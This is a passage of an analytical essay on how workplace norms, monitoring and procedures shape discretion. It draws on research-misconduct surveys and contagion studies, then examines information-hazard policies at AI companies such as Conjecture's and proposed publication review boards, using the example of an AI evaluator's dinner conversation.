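- Written rules: if her contract banned all talk about test methods, she could refuse to answer and blame the contract.
- Monitoring and sanctions: she might keep quiet because she expects her employer to find out and punish her.
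- What colleagues do: if she has often heard senior evaluators swap methods at conferences, answering will seem normal.
- What colleagues expect: if she thinks her team would be dismayed to hear that she had told him, she has a reason to stay silent even if nobody could punish her.

What colleagues do can conflict with what they expect of others. At the Spanish hospital that Beltran-Aroca and colleagues studied, staff discussed identifiable patients in lifts and on stairs, though most of them would presumably have said this was wrong. A junior doctor there could hear from her colleagues that confidentiality matters but learn from their behaviour that discussing patients in the lift is acceptable.

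The four also differ in where they work. Monitoring probably explains much of the success of the warning emails to hospital staff who had opened patients' files, but nobody monitors a conversation over dinner. Colleagues' expectations can still influence the evaluator there, as long as she cares what they think.

Written rules seem to do little by themselves. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* points out that questionable practices persist even though all Dutch universities have adopted the same code of conduct for research. We can't tell how much worse things would be without the code, because there are no similar universities that lack one. But a meta-analysis covering more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work found that merely having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once the researchers allowed for other features of the organisation,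 whereas enforcing one did.

### Comparing people with their surroundings

The same meta-analysis compared the effects of the person making the choice ("bad apples"), the moral issue at stake ("bad cases") and the organisation ("bad barrels"), and found that all three mattered. Unexpectedly, several causes were better at predicting what people did than what they intended to do, which suggests that many unethical choices are impulsive. However, many of the studies relied on what people said they had done or would do, and the researchers called for studies that examine all three kinds of cause together.

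Without such studies, each side can make its favoured cause look stronger by leaving out the other side's. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Bad Apples or Bad Leaders?* says that employees low in conscientiousness and agreeableness are more likely to misbehave at work, but criticises personality research for leaving out what their leaders do.

In 2017, Haven, Tijdink and colleagues surveyed researchers in Amsterdam for *Explaining variance in perceived research misbehavior* (2021), and received 1,298 usable responses, a 17 percent response rate. They asked respondents which kinds of misbehaviour they had seen around them and how they rated their department's research climate, including its norms, supervision and resources. Climate explained 22 percent of the variation in how often people had seen misbehaviour, pressures from the publication system explained 16 percent, and individual factors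 explained 7 percent.

Haven and colleagues measured gender, academic rank and field as individual factors, but not character traits such as honesty or carelessness. These figures therefore do not show that surroundings matter three times as much as character, and the 7 percent is almost no evidence about whether discretion is a trait.

The 22 percent is also hard to interpret because each respondent both rated the climate and reported the misbehaviour. Someone who has fallen out with her department will probably give a bad account of both. We also can't assume that her colleagues share her view, even though researchers define an organisation's climate as the meaning its members share. *Perceptions of research integrity climate differ between academic ranks and disciplinary fields* found such differences in the same city. A better test would be to have half of each department rate the climate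 and check whether their ratings predict what the other half do.

The share of researchers who have seen misbehaviour is a rough measure of how common it is. In surveys cited by *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices*, 2 to 3 percent of researchers admitted to fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, while 14 to 30 percent had observed it in colleagues. Dishonest answers could explain some of the gap, but if 3 percent misbehave and five different colleagues notice each of them, 15 percent will have seen something. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,709 researchers in five countries and found that many had used questionable practices, but not systematically. Haven and colleagues recorded only whether a respondent had ever seen each kind of misbehaviour, so a department with a few lapses could look much like one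 where they happen every week.

### The Dutch national survey

In a larger survey, reported in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) asked researchers across the Netherlands about their own conduct and received 6,813 completed questionnaires. The response rate was about 21 percent at the eight institutions where they could calculate it. Among respondents, 51.3 percent said they had frequently engaged in at least one of 11 questionable practices in the previous three years.

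Respondents also rated how well their peers followed the norms of science. Each one-standard-deviation increase in this rating was associated with 9 percent lower odds of frequently engaging in a questionable practice (interval 3 to 14 percent). This small difference would lower the share who do so from 51 percent to about 49, while a one-standard-deviation rise in publication pressure would raise it to about 56.

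The true influence of peers could be larger than this, because Gopalakrishna and colleagues adjusted for respondents' own commitment to scientific norms. People may get that commitment from their peers, in which case the adjustment hides part of the effect. The influence could also be smaller, because someone who cuts corners has a motive to believe that everybody else does too, which would produce a link even if peers had no influence.

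Respondents rated their own endorsement of the norms at 6.1 out of 7 on average, but their peers' adherence at only 4.2. Endorsing a norm is easier than following it, so both figures could be accurate. But if researchers underestimate how much their colleagues care, an employer could strengthen expectations simply by telling staff what their colleagues think.

For fabrication and falsification, the researchers used a method in which chance determines some of the answers, so that no single answer incriminates anyone. An estimated 8.3 percent of respondents had done one or the other. The odds were 37 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in how likely respondents thought reviewers were to catch questionable practices. Peers' norms showed no clear link, but the interval ran from 15 percent lower odds to 65 percent higher, so norms could easily have the same modest benefit here as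 they do for lesser offences. These results therefore don't show that monitoring prevents serious misconduct and norms do not.

Several of the most common of the survey's 11 practices are failures to disclose, such as not submitting valid negative results for publication (17.5 percent) or saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0 percent). None involves leaking a secret, so if the survey is relevant to discretion at all, it is mainly as evidence about withholding too much.

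### The selection problem

Discreet people may choose discreet employers, so a difference in discretion between workplaces doesn't show that the workplace causes it. Suppose that careful researchers let something slip once a year and careless ones five times a year, wherever they work. If a secretive laboratory attracts more careful people, so that they make up 80 percent of its staff but only 20 percent at a more relaxed laboratory, the secretive laboratory will average 1.8 slips per person a year and the relaxed one 4.2, even though neither changes how careful anyone is.

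Employers also choose their staff, and people leave places they dislike. *Leaving academia*, a study of PhD researchers, found weak to moderate correlations between research climate and questionable practices. If scrupulous students are more likely to leave departments where such practices are common, the correlations would appear even if climate did not change anyone's conduct.

Some American financial advisory firms persistently engage in misconduct while others have clean records, which supports the premise that conduct varies between workplaces. But selection also appears to matter, because firms with unsophisticated customers can profit from dishonest advisers, and advisers can take many of their clients with them when they move. *Misconduct and market implications* (2026) therefore examines how firms and advisers match, and lists individual, co-worker and firm-level causes of misconduct.

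### When colleagues change by accident

Researchers can largely avoid the selection problem when people get new colleagues through something other than their own choice. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) begins with Stratton Oakmont, an American brokerage notorious for fraud. After regulators expelled it from the industry, many of its advisers joined other firms, and their new colleagues soon began to commit similar frauds. The advisers may have spread the fraud, or the firms that hired them may already have tolerated it. In the University of Kentucky's *Gatton Prof Finds Financial Fraud Can Be Contagious*, Gerken says it is difficult to tell contagion from a "birds of a feather" explanation.

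Dimmock and colleagues studied mergers between firms, which give advisers at some branches new colleagues but not advisers at others. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct if the colleagues they met through the merger had a history of it. The published version of *Is Fraud Contagious?* compares branches of the same merging firm, so a new rule or policy that applied to every branch could not explain the result.

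In an article for the American Association for Physician Leadership, the researchers add that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones, and that bad behaviour appears easier to learn from co-workers than good. This may be partly because a low rate of misconduct has little room to fall. If an adviser has a 1 percent chance of committing misconduct in a year, a dishonest colleague could raise it to 3 percent, but even the best colleague could only lower it to zero. Good influence might therefore be just as strong but much harder to detect.

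Misconduct seems to spread among police officers too. Researchers followed about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014, and used the changes in colleagues when officers switched groups to estimate peers' influence. A 10 percent increase in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's later misconduct by 8 percent. For example, if the peers' rate rose from 10 cases per hundred people to 11, an officer's 10 percent risk would rise to 10.8 percent. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* quotes Ojmarrh Mitchell, a criminologist who wrote a commentary on the study, as saying the results indicate a causal relationship. But the study's measure of misconduct included accusations, and officers in the same group may attract accusations for the same reasons, such as working in a difficult district.

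*Do Peers Matter in the Police Academy?* (Rivera, 2025) guards better against selection because it uses a lottery that influences which recruits train together in Chicago. Officers who had trained with more women and older recruits, groups that police less aggressively, later made fewer low-level arrests. Low-level arrests aren't misconduct, but the study shows that people's conduct at work can depend on colleagues they did not choose.

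Rivera's result is also a problem for the norm account. The officers had left the academy, so if they were responding only to the expectations of the people around them, their old classmates' influence should have faded. The advisers from Stratton Oakmont likewise seem to have taken their habits with them. New company apparently changed the newcomers much less than it changed the people they joined. Colleagues can evidently leave people with lasting habits, and perhaps with techniques, since committing a fraud similar to a new colleague's may require him to explain how it works.

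### Peer norms and information security

Research on information security is closer to discretion, but most of it is weaker evidence. In a survey of four Finnish companies, 919 of 3,130 employees replied, and those who felt more social pressure to follow security policies were more likely to say they complied. The survey has the same weakness as the Amsterdam one, because the same people reported both the pressure and the compliance.

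One field experiment tried to change behaviour by appealing to norms. A Dutch local government department that handled sensitive information required its 265 employees to wear a badge on a lanyard in its secure office, so that intruders would stand out. Observers found that only 47 percent did. After the researchers put up reminder stickers, compliance rose to 53 percent, but the interval for the change (−1 to 15 points) included zero. The researchers then added mirrors with a life-size picture of the lanyard, intended to make employees think about how they looked to others and what the department expected. The mirrors made no detectable difference (interval −9 to 7 points).

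The lanyard experiment is weak evidence against the power of norms because its reminders depicted a norm that the staff did not share. More than half of employees were not wearing the lanyard when the experiment began, so anyone in the office could see that ignoring the rule was normal. Some didn't believe the rule was necessary, and a few found the reminders so irritating that somebody glued a picture of a model over one. The department's head had planned to hand lanyards to new employees himself, which would have shown that he cared about the policy, but he dropped the idea after the complaints.

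Real information about other people's conduct may work better. *Improving Internet Security Through Social Information and Social Comparison* describes a study of 1,718 computer networks in eight countries, in which researchers published rankings of networks by how much spam they sent. The networks exposed to publicity cut their outgoing spam by about 16 percent. But the more spam the worst network sent, the less likely the others were to reduce theirs, presumably because they looked good by comparison. The networks belonged to organisations that may have feared for their reputations, so the result may not apply to individuals. If it does, staff whose employer tells them about a colleague's major leak may start to see their own small indiscretions as harmless.

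### How newcomers learn what may be said

In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey argue that every organisation has secrets and that keeping them is a form of work. They distinguish formal secrecy, which depends on laws, rules and surveillance, from informal secrecy, which depends on trust and social norms. Confidential gossip is a typical example of informal secrecy.

A newcomer can't learn all of this from a rulebook. The chapter on formal secrecy in *Secrecy at Work* compares such secrecy to walls and corridors, because its rules block some routes for information and create others. But the chapter argues that formal secrecy does not follow clear principles or arise simply because the organisation needs it. If so, even someone who knows every rule must watch colleagues to learn which secrets matter. *How Employees Learn Compliance Behavior* (2022) similarly treats new employees' attitudes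 to security policies as learned from both formal and social cues.

A newcomer could learn discretion from confidential gossip. Suppose a colleague tells her that a project is in trouble and adds that this is just between them. She learns that the subject is sensitive and that the colleague counts her among the people who may know about it. She then hears more if she keeps the story to herself, while people go quiet when she enters the room if she repeats it to the wrong person. This is a plausible reconstruction, since Costas and Grey did not study confidential gossip empirically, and nobody has shown how often it happens or how well it works.

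Some secret projects rely on people who know only part of the secret. In a historical case study of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, Borpujari (2021) describes a grey area of "open secrecy" between concealing and revealing, occupied by people whom the project had only partly included. Partial inclusion lets an organisation trust people to different degrees, but it may also make those who know more lonely. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy (2024), in *Secrets at work*, write that organisational secrets create social divides between those who must keep them and everyone else. An evaluator who can't discuss her work with most of her colleagues may especially value a friend who understands it.

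If newcomers do learn this way, their colleagues are teaching them. They get examples, practice on small secrets, and quick reactions from people whose opinion matters to them, which is more than most courses offer. Mentoring may influence young scientists similarly. The skill and norm accounts then differ mainly over what a newcomer retains when she changes jobs. She should be able to judge a new kind of secret at a new employer if she has learned why some things are sensitive, but if she has only learned what earns disapproval in one office, her conduct should change as soon as the disapproval stops. Nobody seems to have followed people from job to job to see which happens.

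Colleagues can also teach badly, since their approval doesn't show whether a disclosure did any harm.

### When the norm is silence

The same pressures that stop leaks can stop people from reporting danger. If the evaluator's team regards all talk about test results as disloyal, she may not tell anyone outside the team that a model has failed a safety test, even someone who needs to know. Gopalakrishna and colleagues raise a related worry that newcomers may be afraid to admit their mistakes in research groups where people can't discuss mistakes openly.

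Secrecy can also stop people from asking whether they ought to be keeping a secret. *Legitimating Organizational Secrecy* describes how managers justified secrecy about downsizing by appealing to their organisation's values and ways of working. Such justifications encourage moral disengagement, in which people stop treating their conduct as a moral question, and help it spread from individuals to a whole group. Someone who privately thinks the staff deserve a warning then hears only reasons for silence, and may conclude that she is the only one with doubts.

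Defenders of the norm account could answer that this is a complaint about bad norms, and that an employer can cultivate better ones. A team can expect its members to keep a dangerous method secret and also to report a dangerous fault. The Caldicott Principles set a similar expectation for health staff. That answer is right in principle, but such a norm is harder to learn by imitation. A newcomer can see at once that nobody talks about work in the canteen, but she may wait years to see a colleague break a confidence for a good reason. If he does it properly, by telling only the person who needs to know, she will probably never hear about it.

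Habits that worked well in one place can also fail in another. A biologist from a university department where everyone presents unfinished results may reveal too much when she joins a laboratory whose results are hazardous. A former intelligence officer who joins a public health agency may withhold a warning that doctors need. Both are doing what their old colleagues would have approved of, so they may not feel enough doubt to check with their new ones. Even the reticence of people who worry about AI and biological risk developed among colleagues with particular fears.

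## Judging information hazards in AI work

AI companies can't rely much on the field's habits of discretion, because researchers used to share most of their papers, code and data freely. Some companies now limit which employees may know about a project, and researchers have proposed review boards and levels of disclosure for deciding what to publish. These measures mostly take decisions away from individuals and do little to teach anyone to judge an information hazard. Evidence on how well they work is scarce.

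### What AI companies do now

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Signatories commit to background checks on staff who may gain access to the parameters of unreleased models, training on recognising and reporting insider threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity. The training could help an employee notice a colleague copying files for a competitor, but it has little to do with whether she should tell an honest friend about a result. The British government's voluntary *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* likewise begins with raising awareness of security threats.

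OpenAI reportedly restricts information to employees who need to know it, a practice called "information tenting". According to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times, employees could discuss the o1 model only with colleagues cleared for the project. SiliconANGLE (2025) adds that OpenAI now vets staff more closely, but notes that the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to the company. Gizmodo reports a former engineer's account that OpenAI also divided its internal messaging into separate workspaces and barred engineers from discussing their projects in detail outside the company.

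Tenting spares most employees from having to judge what is safe to share, since they can't reveal what they have never heard. It also stops them from helping with the tented work, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines the company's security goal as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not treat the roadmap's goals as hard commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers publishing and redacting the company's risk reports and having outsiders review them. An employee in conversation has a few seconds to decide what to disclose, rather than the weeks a company can take over a report.

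There appear to be no evaluations of training in infohazard judgement for AI staff in company policies, official codes or recent research proposals, and no figures comparing leaks before and after a company restricted access. Companies may have tested these measures privately, but until they publish results, their policies are evidence only of what they intend to do.

### The Conjecture policy

An unusually detailed set of rules for staff comes from Conjecture, a company that worked on AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Staff assign each project one of three levels:

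- secret: only named individuals may know about it
- private: members of particular groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another organisation
- public: anyone may know, though staff should still use discretion

Every secret or private project has a document listing who knows about it and any details they may share more widely. An appointed coordinator, originally the chief executive, has access to every project and settles doubtful cases. Anyone can ask to start a secret project, and the coordinator must agree unless he has a good objection. Before telling someone new, a member asks the project leader and then gives everyone on the list a chance to object. Deliberate leaks lead to dismissal, but staff are encouraged to report mistakes quickly and are promised leniency.

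Conjecture's reason for all this is that "trust does not scale". If each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. If each has a 99 percent chance, it rises to about 74 percent. Conjecture concludes that secrets shared with the whole company will leak. That conclusion is too strong if people are 99 percent reliable, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The calculation also assumes that people's lapses are independent.

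Even so, it shows why a company might limit who knows a secret before it pays for training. Training that halved the 5 percent failure rate would raise the chance that all 30 people keep the secret from 21 to 47 percent. Telling only five people, with no training, would raise it to 77 percent.

The procedure makes releasing information much harder than withholding it. Before a private project becomes public, every member must agree, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Suppose each of five members wrongly objects to one in ten useful releases. If their errors are independent, about 41 percent of useful releases will face at least one objection. Conjecture accepted this kind of drawback because it thought a leak could be catastrophic, but it also wrote that most ideas are valuable only when people share them.

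Conjecture's policy depends on its employees and culture as well as on procedure. The company preferred not to employ people who struggle to keep secrets, but doubted that applicants could predict whether they would struggle. It also expected stress and isolation to make leaks more likely, and considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects. It wanted employees to be able to keep secrets without social penalty, which is a norm that an employer has to build.

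The policy offers little help in deciding whether a finding is hazardous. It gives five examples, such as leaking a technique for training models faster, and leaves other cases to the project leader and the coordinator. A stand-alone version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), is still on the company's website, but that doesn't show whether staff still follow it. There is also no public count of the leaks the policy prevented or the useful conversations it stopped.

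### Review before publication

A larger company could give the decision to a committee. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann et al.) reviews practices in biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology and proposes that AI companies set up Catastrophic Risk Review Boards. Each board would have at least one member from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Before the company published a paper or shared a model, the board would read the abstract, approve anything plainly harmless, and examine the rest. It could then recommend publishing, withholding, or publishing with some details removed.

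Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need full review at the publication rates of the time. That keeps the workload small but gives board members little practice. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that members may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper that the company's leaders are excited about. Reviewing papers also won't catch what researchers have already told their friends.

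Their second proposal is that researchers complete a questionnaire about a finding's risks and benefits before releasing it. Checklists have reduced fatal complications in surgery, but surgical teams usually work through clear steps and soon see how the patient does. Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers may fill in the questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made. The iGEM students who worked through a series of questions about risk did not, on average, change their ratings.

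Their third proposal could do more for learning. Researchers would write up a hazardous finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted repository, with a statement of why they withheld it. They would publish it when another team reported much the same thing, and the timestamp would let them prove that they found it first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram. A company that kept such a repository would learn how long each secret lasted, and could check how well its reviewers had predicted this. It wouldn't learn how much harm the delay had prevented. The delay could hold back findings that safety researchers need, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting researchers appeal.

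More recent proposals do more to address needless secrecy. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) suggests that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, require authors to list their safety claims and disclose the supporting evidence by default. Authors who think disclosure is dangerous would show the evidence to a confidential panel, which could overrule them. If they couldn't show it even to the panel, they could mention the claim as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe. This restriction might discourage authors from claiming a hazard merely to avoid scrutiny.

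*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and would replace informal discretion with a committee decision that others can contest. A trial of the scoring system for Navaie's wider code of research practice found high agreement on eight papers (kappa of 0.79). This doesn't show that a committee would agree about hazards, because the trial scored how well papers met standards such as independent verification. The biology experts who barely agreed beyond chance had a different task, which was to recommend precautions for risky projects.

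### Why AI cases are hard to teach

A trainer preparing staff for these decisions would need practice cases with defensible answers, and such cases are hard to write for AI work.

The right decision about sharing a result can change within months. A secret loses most of its value when another team publishes the same result. A harmless finding can also become dangerous. Nonlinear, an organisation set up to start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, includes this possibility in its digest of writing on information hazards. If a course has 30 cases and the right answer changes in a tenth of them every three months, about ten of the course's answers will be wrong after a year. Trainers would do better to teach which facts matter, such as who else has the result, and to ask trainees what news would change their minds.

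Experts may not know the right answer to a case even when they write it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting how changing the inputs to AI development will affect what models can do. A biologist, by contrast, can at least check whether a pathogen is on an official list.

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Some worry mainly about criminals misusing AI, others about companies racing to build systems that nobody can control. A cheaper way to train models may seem fairly harmless to the first group and alarming to the second. Conjecture considered it hazardous for outsiders to learn that it was interested in a published technique, because this might draw attention to the technique. Someone who thinks published information is safe to discuss would call that judgment wrong.

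Finally, the same details can serve both safety and misuse. Conjecture expected alignment research to turn up ways of making AI more capable. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted companies to share general insights widely but detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies, because disclosure helps people prepare but too much detail may help someone do harm. This is a sensible default, but outsiders often need the detail to find mistakes. None of the ten alignment papers in a pilot study by Navaie cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that such checks are already rare, and withholding detail would make them harder.

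### Deferring to someone else's fears

Researchers disagree so much about AI risk that each of them will sometimes hear a secret that seems trivial. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, an online essay, argues that they should keep it anyway. An "exfohazard" is information that is safe for one person to know but dangerous if it spreads. If everyone felt free to repeat whatever seemed harmless to them, the essay argues, either dangerous secrets would get out or people would stop confiding in anyone who didn't share their views.

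Taken literally, the rule would let anyone silence anyone else. The essay gives the example of a stranger in the street who insists that birds are an exfohazard and that you must never mention them. It therefore makes an exception for anything you already knew or later discover for yourself. A reader objected that this wasn't enough, asking why he should defer to Bob if Alice tells him about her research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it dangerous. The reply was that he needn't, because only the fears of the person who told him count.

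With that clarification, the rule comes close to ordinary confidentiality, and the objector accepted it. It is slightly stricter, since people readily keep a friend's illness private but may feel entitled to repeat a technical claim they think is wrong. The exception is also easy to misuse unintentionally, because someone who has heard a secret may drift towards the same idea in his own research and believe he discovered it independently.

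I think the narrow rule is right for most confidences, and it is unusually easy to teach because the listener only has to work out who told him and whether that person would object, not how dangerous the information is. But it gives no way to correct Alice if she is wrong and other people need her result. A review board could hear an appeal, as long as Alice has agreed to share the result with its members. The rule also shouldn't protect an employer that hides a danger. Companies that sign the European code commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. One sign of this, according to the code, is that a company doesn't retaliate against people who have good grounds for reporting serious risks to the authorities.

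### Newcomers who say too little

Some people who work on biological risk complain that people are too cautious, particularly in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Nonlinear quotes a survey of the movement in which a few people said that certain groups were far more cautious about information hazards than experts thought necessary, and that this harmed the community.

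The critics argue that newcomers can't find out what they are allowed to say. Senior people disagree about what is safe to discuss, and they can't easily correct a junior colleague without discussing the hazard itself. Newcomers therefore keep to a few ideas they know are acceptable, such as stockpiling protective equipment, and defer to their seniors without understanding why. Outsiders become suspicious of policies whose advocates won't give reasons.

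This account of how over-withholding spreads is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of a few people, and nobody has counted the useful conversations that didn't take place. People frustrated by silence have a reason to complain about it, while someone who prevented a leak by keeping quiet will probably never know they did.

The critics propose writing a manual with clearer guidance and setting up an advice line, where a newcomer could text a trusted person to ask whether an idea is hazardous and where to discuss it. The manual would help with common cases, but a cautious one, which some critics would accept, might make excessive silence official policy.

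The advice line is more promising because it would give newcomers quick feedback, which experience rarely provides. The adviser could also turn old questions into practice cases for others. But a text message describing a hazardous idea would spread the hazard, so newcomers would need a secure channel and some training in how to ask without giving details. An organisation should have several advisers answer the same sample questions before it relies on one of them, since they may disagree as much as the biology experts did.

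### The evaluator at dinner

The AI evaluator, too, would benefit from an adviser when her friend from another laboratory asks over dinner about the test she has found a new method for. A course could prepare her for some of the judgments she has to make in that conversation, and a procedure could make some of the others unnecessary.

| Part of discretion | What a course could practise | What depends on her | What a procedure could remove |
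|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rule | Recalling who may hear about test methods | Very little | The gap in her contract, which doesn't cover conversations |
| Noticing | Spotting a sensitive question in ordinary talk | How alert she is late in a pleasant evening | Some of the need to notice, if she never discusses test methods outside work |
| Judging | Asking who could misuse the method, who needs it and who already has it | Her technical knowledge, and honesty about her motives | The need to decide alone and at once |
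| Acting | Refusing aloud while a colleague plays the disappointed friend | How much she wants to please or impress him | Some of the awkwardness, if everyone in her job gives the same answer |

Her employer could help her most by giving her a standard reply. She might tell anyone who asks that she doesn't discuss test methods outside work, but that their team can contact hers. She has to say this every time, even when she has found nothing, because refusing only when she had a secret would reveal that she had one.

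Under Conjecture's policy, staff should be open about following secrecy rules when someone asks directly, but should avoid implying that they know anything hazardous. A standard reply lets them do both, because they give the same answer whether or not they know something hazardous.

The evaluator may feel that she has to decide tonight because her friend flies home in the morning. In a similar practice scenario attached to Conjecture's policy, an employee meets someone with an idea related to a secret project and may not get another chance to talk to them. The suggested response is to go through the usual process anyway, however long it takes. That is good advice for the evaluator too, because almost anything she could say over dinner will still be useful next week.

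Her reply still has to offer her friend a next step, because he has a good reason to ask. Under the European code, companies commit to testing models with methods that draw out dangerous abilities at least as well as the methods of people who would misuse the models. If his laboratory doesn't know about her method, it may fall short of that standard and conclude that a dangerous model is safe. A company that always refused to share such methods would prevent leaks but leave its competitors' models badly tested.

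Her adviser can find out things she can't at the table, such as whether another group has published the method and how well her friend's laboratory protects what it learns. The company could then warn that laboratory, without describing the method, that its tests probably understate what its models can do. If the warning isn't enough, the company could give the details to a few named people there. But the adviser works for a competitor of that laboratory and may call a method hazardous to protect the company's advantage. At least one person without a commercial interest should therefore have a say.

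If she has already told her friend, she should report it before speaking to him again. Conjecture also advises this, because an anxious follow-up call could draw more attention to the method. A course could have her practice reporting, but she is unlikely to do it if she expects to lose her job.

Her position would be different if she worked for an outside organisation that tests companies' models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that outside evaluators give the developer their full findings before publishing anything, and sets out options for what to tell the public, from nothing to a detailed report. One possible agreement would let the developer block publication but still require it to disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. That keeps dangerous details private, but also lets a company hide an embarrassing result. The European code lets evaluators control publication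 of their own findings, subject to confidentiality agreements. It also requires companies to give the EU's AI Office their own reports on each model, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. Regulators can therefore learn about a danger even when the public shouldn't have the details.

### How far evidence from other fields applies

The results about attention probably apply best to AI work, since expertise in AI is unlikely to protect an evaluator from the lapses that busy Swiss office workers made. The office trials apply almost directly to the deceptive emails and calls that AI staff also get, but less well to conversations with honest friends.

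The hospital evidence applies well to files but poorly to speech. An AI company can log who opens a document and send a warning the same night, as the American medical centre did, but it can't log what staff say over dinner. Hospital staff also have a much clearer idea of what they are protecting. A diagnosis stays confidential from year to year, whereas AI staff may disagree about whether a result is hazardous at all. Reminders to wear a lanyard annoyed the Dutch office workers who saw no point in wearing one, and researchers who think a secrecy rule is pointless may react the same way.

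Judging information hazards in AI is most like judging them in biology, where experts also have to guess who might misuse a result. Biology experts agreed very little about precautions, and AI experts may well agree even less, because their categories are less settled. Nuclear secrecy is a less useful comparison. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, American law classifies information about nuclear weapons design by default, which leaves scientists with far fewer decisions to make.

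AI companies could borrow cybersecurity's norm of keeping a vulnerability quiet until there is a fix. The evaluator's method resembles a vulnerability, and her laboratory could keep it quiet while other developers repeat their tests. But a software flaw usually stops mattering once people install the fix, whereas her method might also work on models that developers have already released and can't recall.

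In courses on responsible research, people learn more from cases in which they have to imagine handling the pressure themselves. This is the courses' most transferable result because it doesn't depend on the subject. However, the courses only measured judgement on paper and didn't track what people disclosed.

An AI company could test a course on judging information hazards on its own staff, but most teams with access to a dangerous result are too small. Detecting even a medium-sized effect takes about 65 people in each group, so a company of 30 would have to pool its results with several others. The companies could use invented findings to avoid exchanging real secrets, but their experts would first have to agree on which findings an employee should share.
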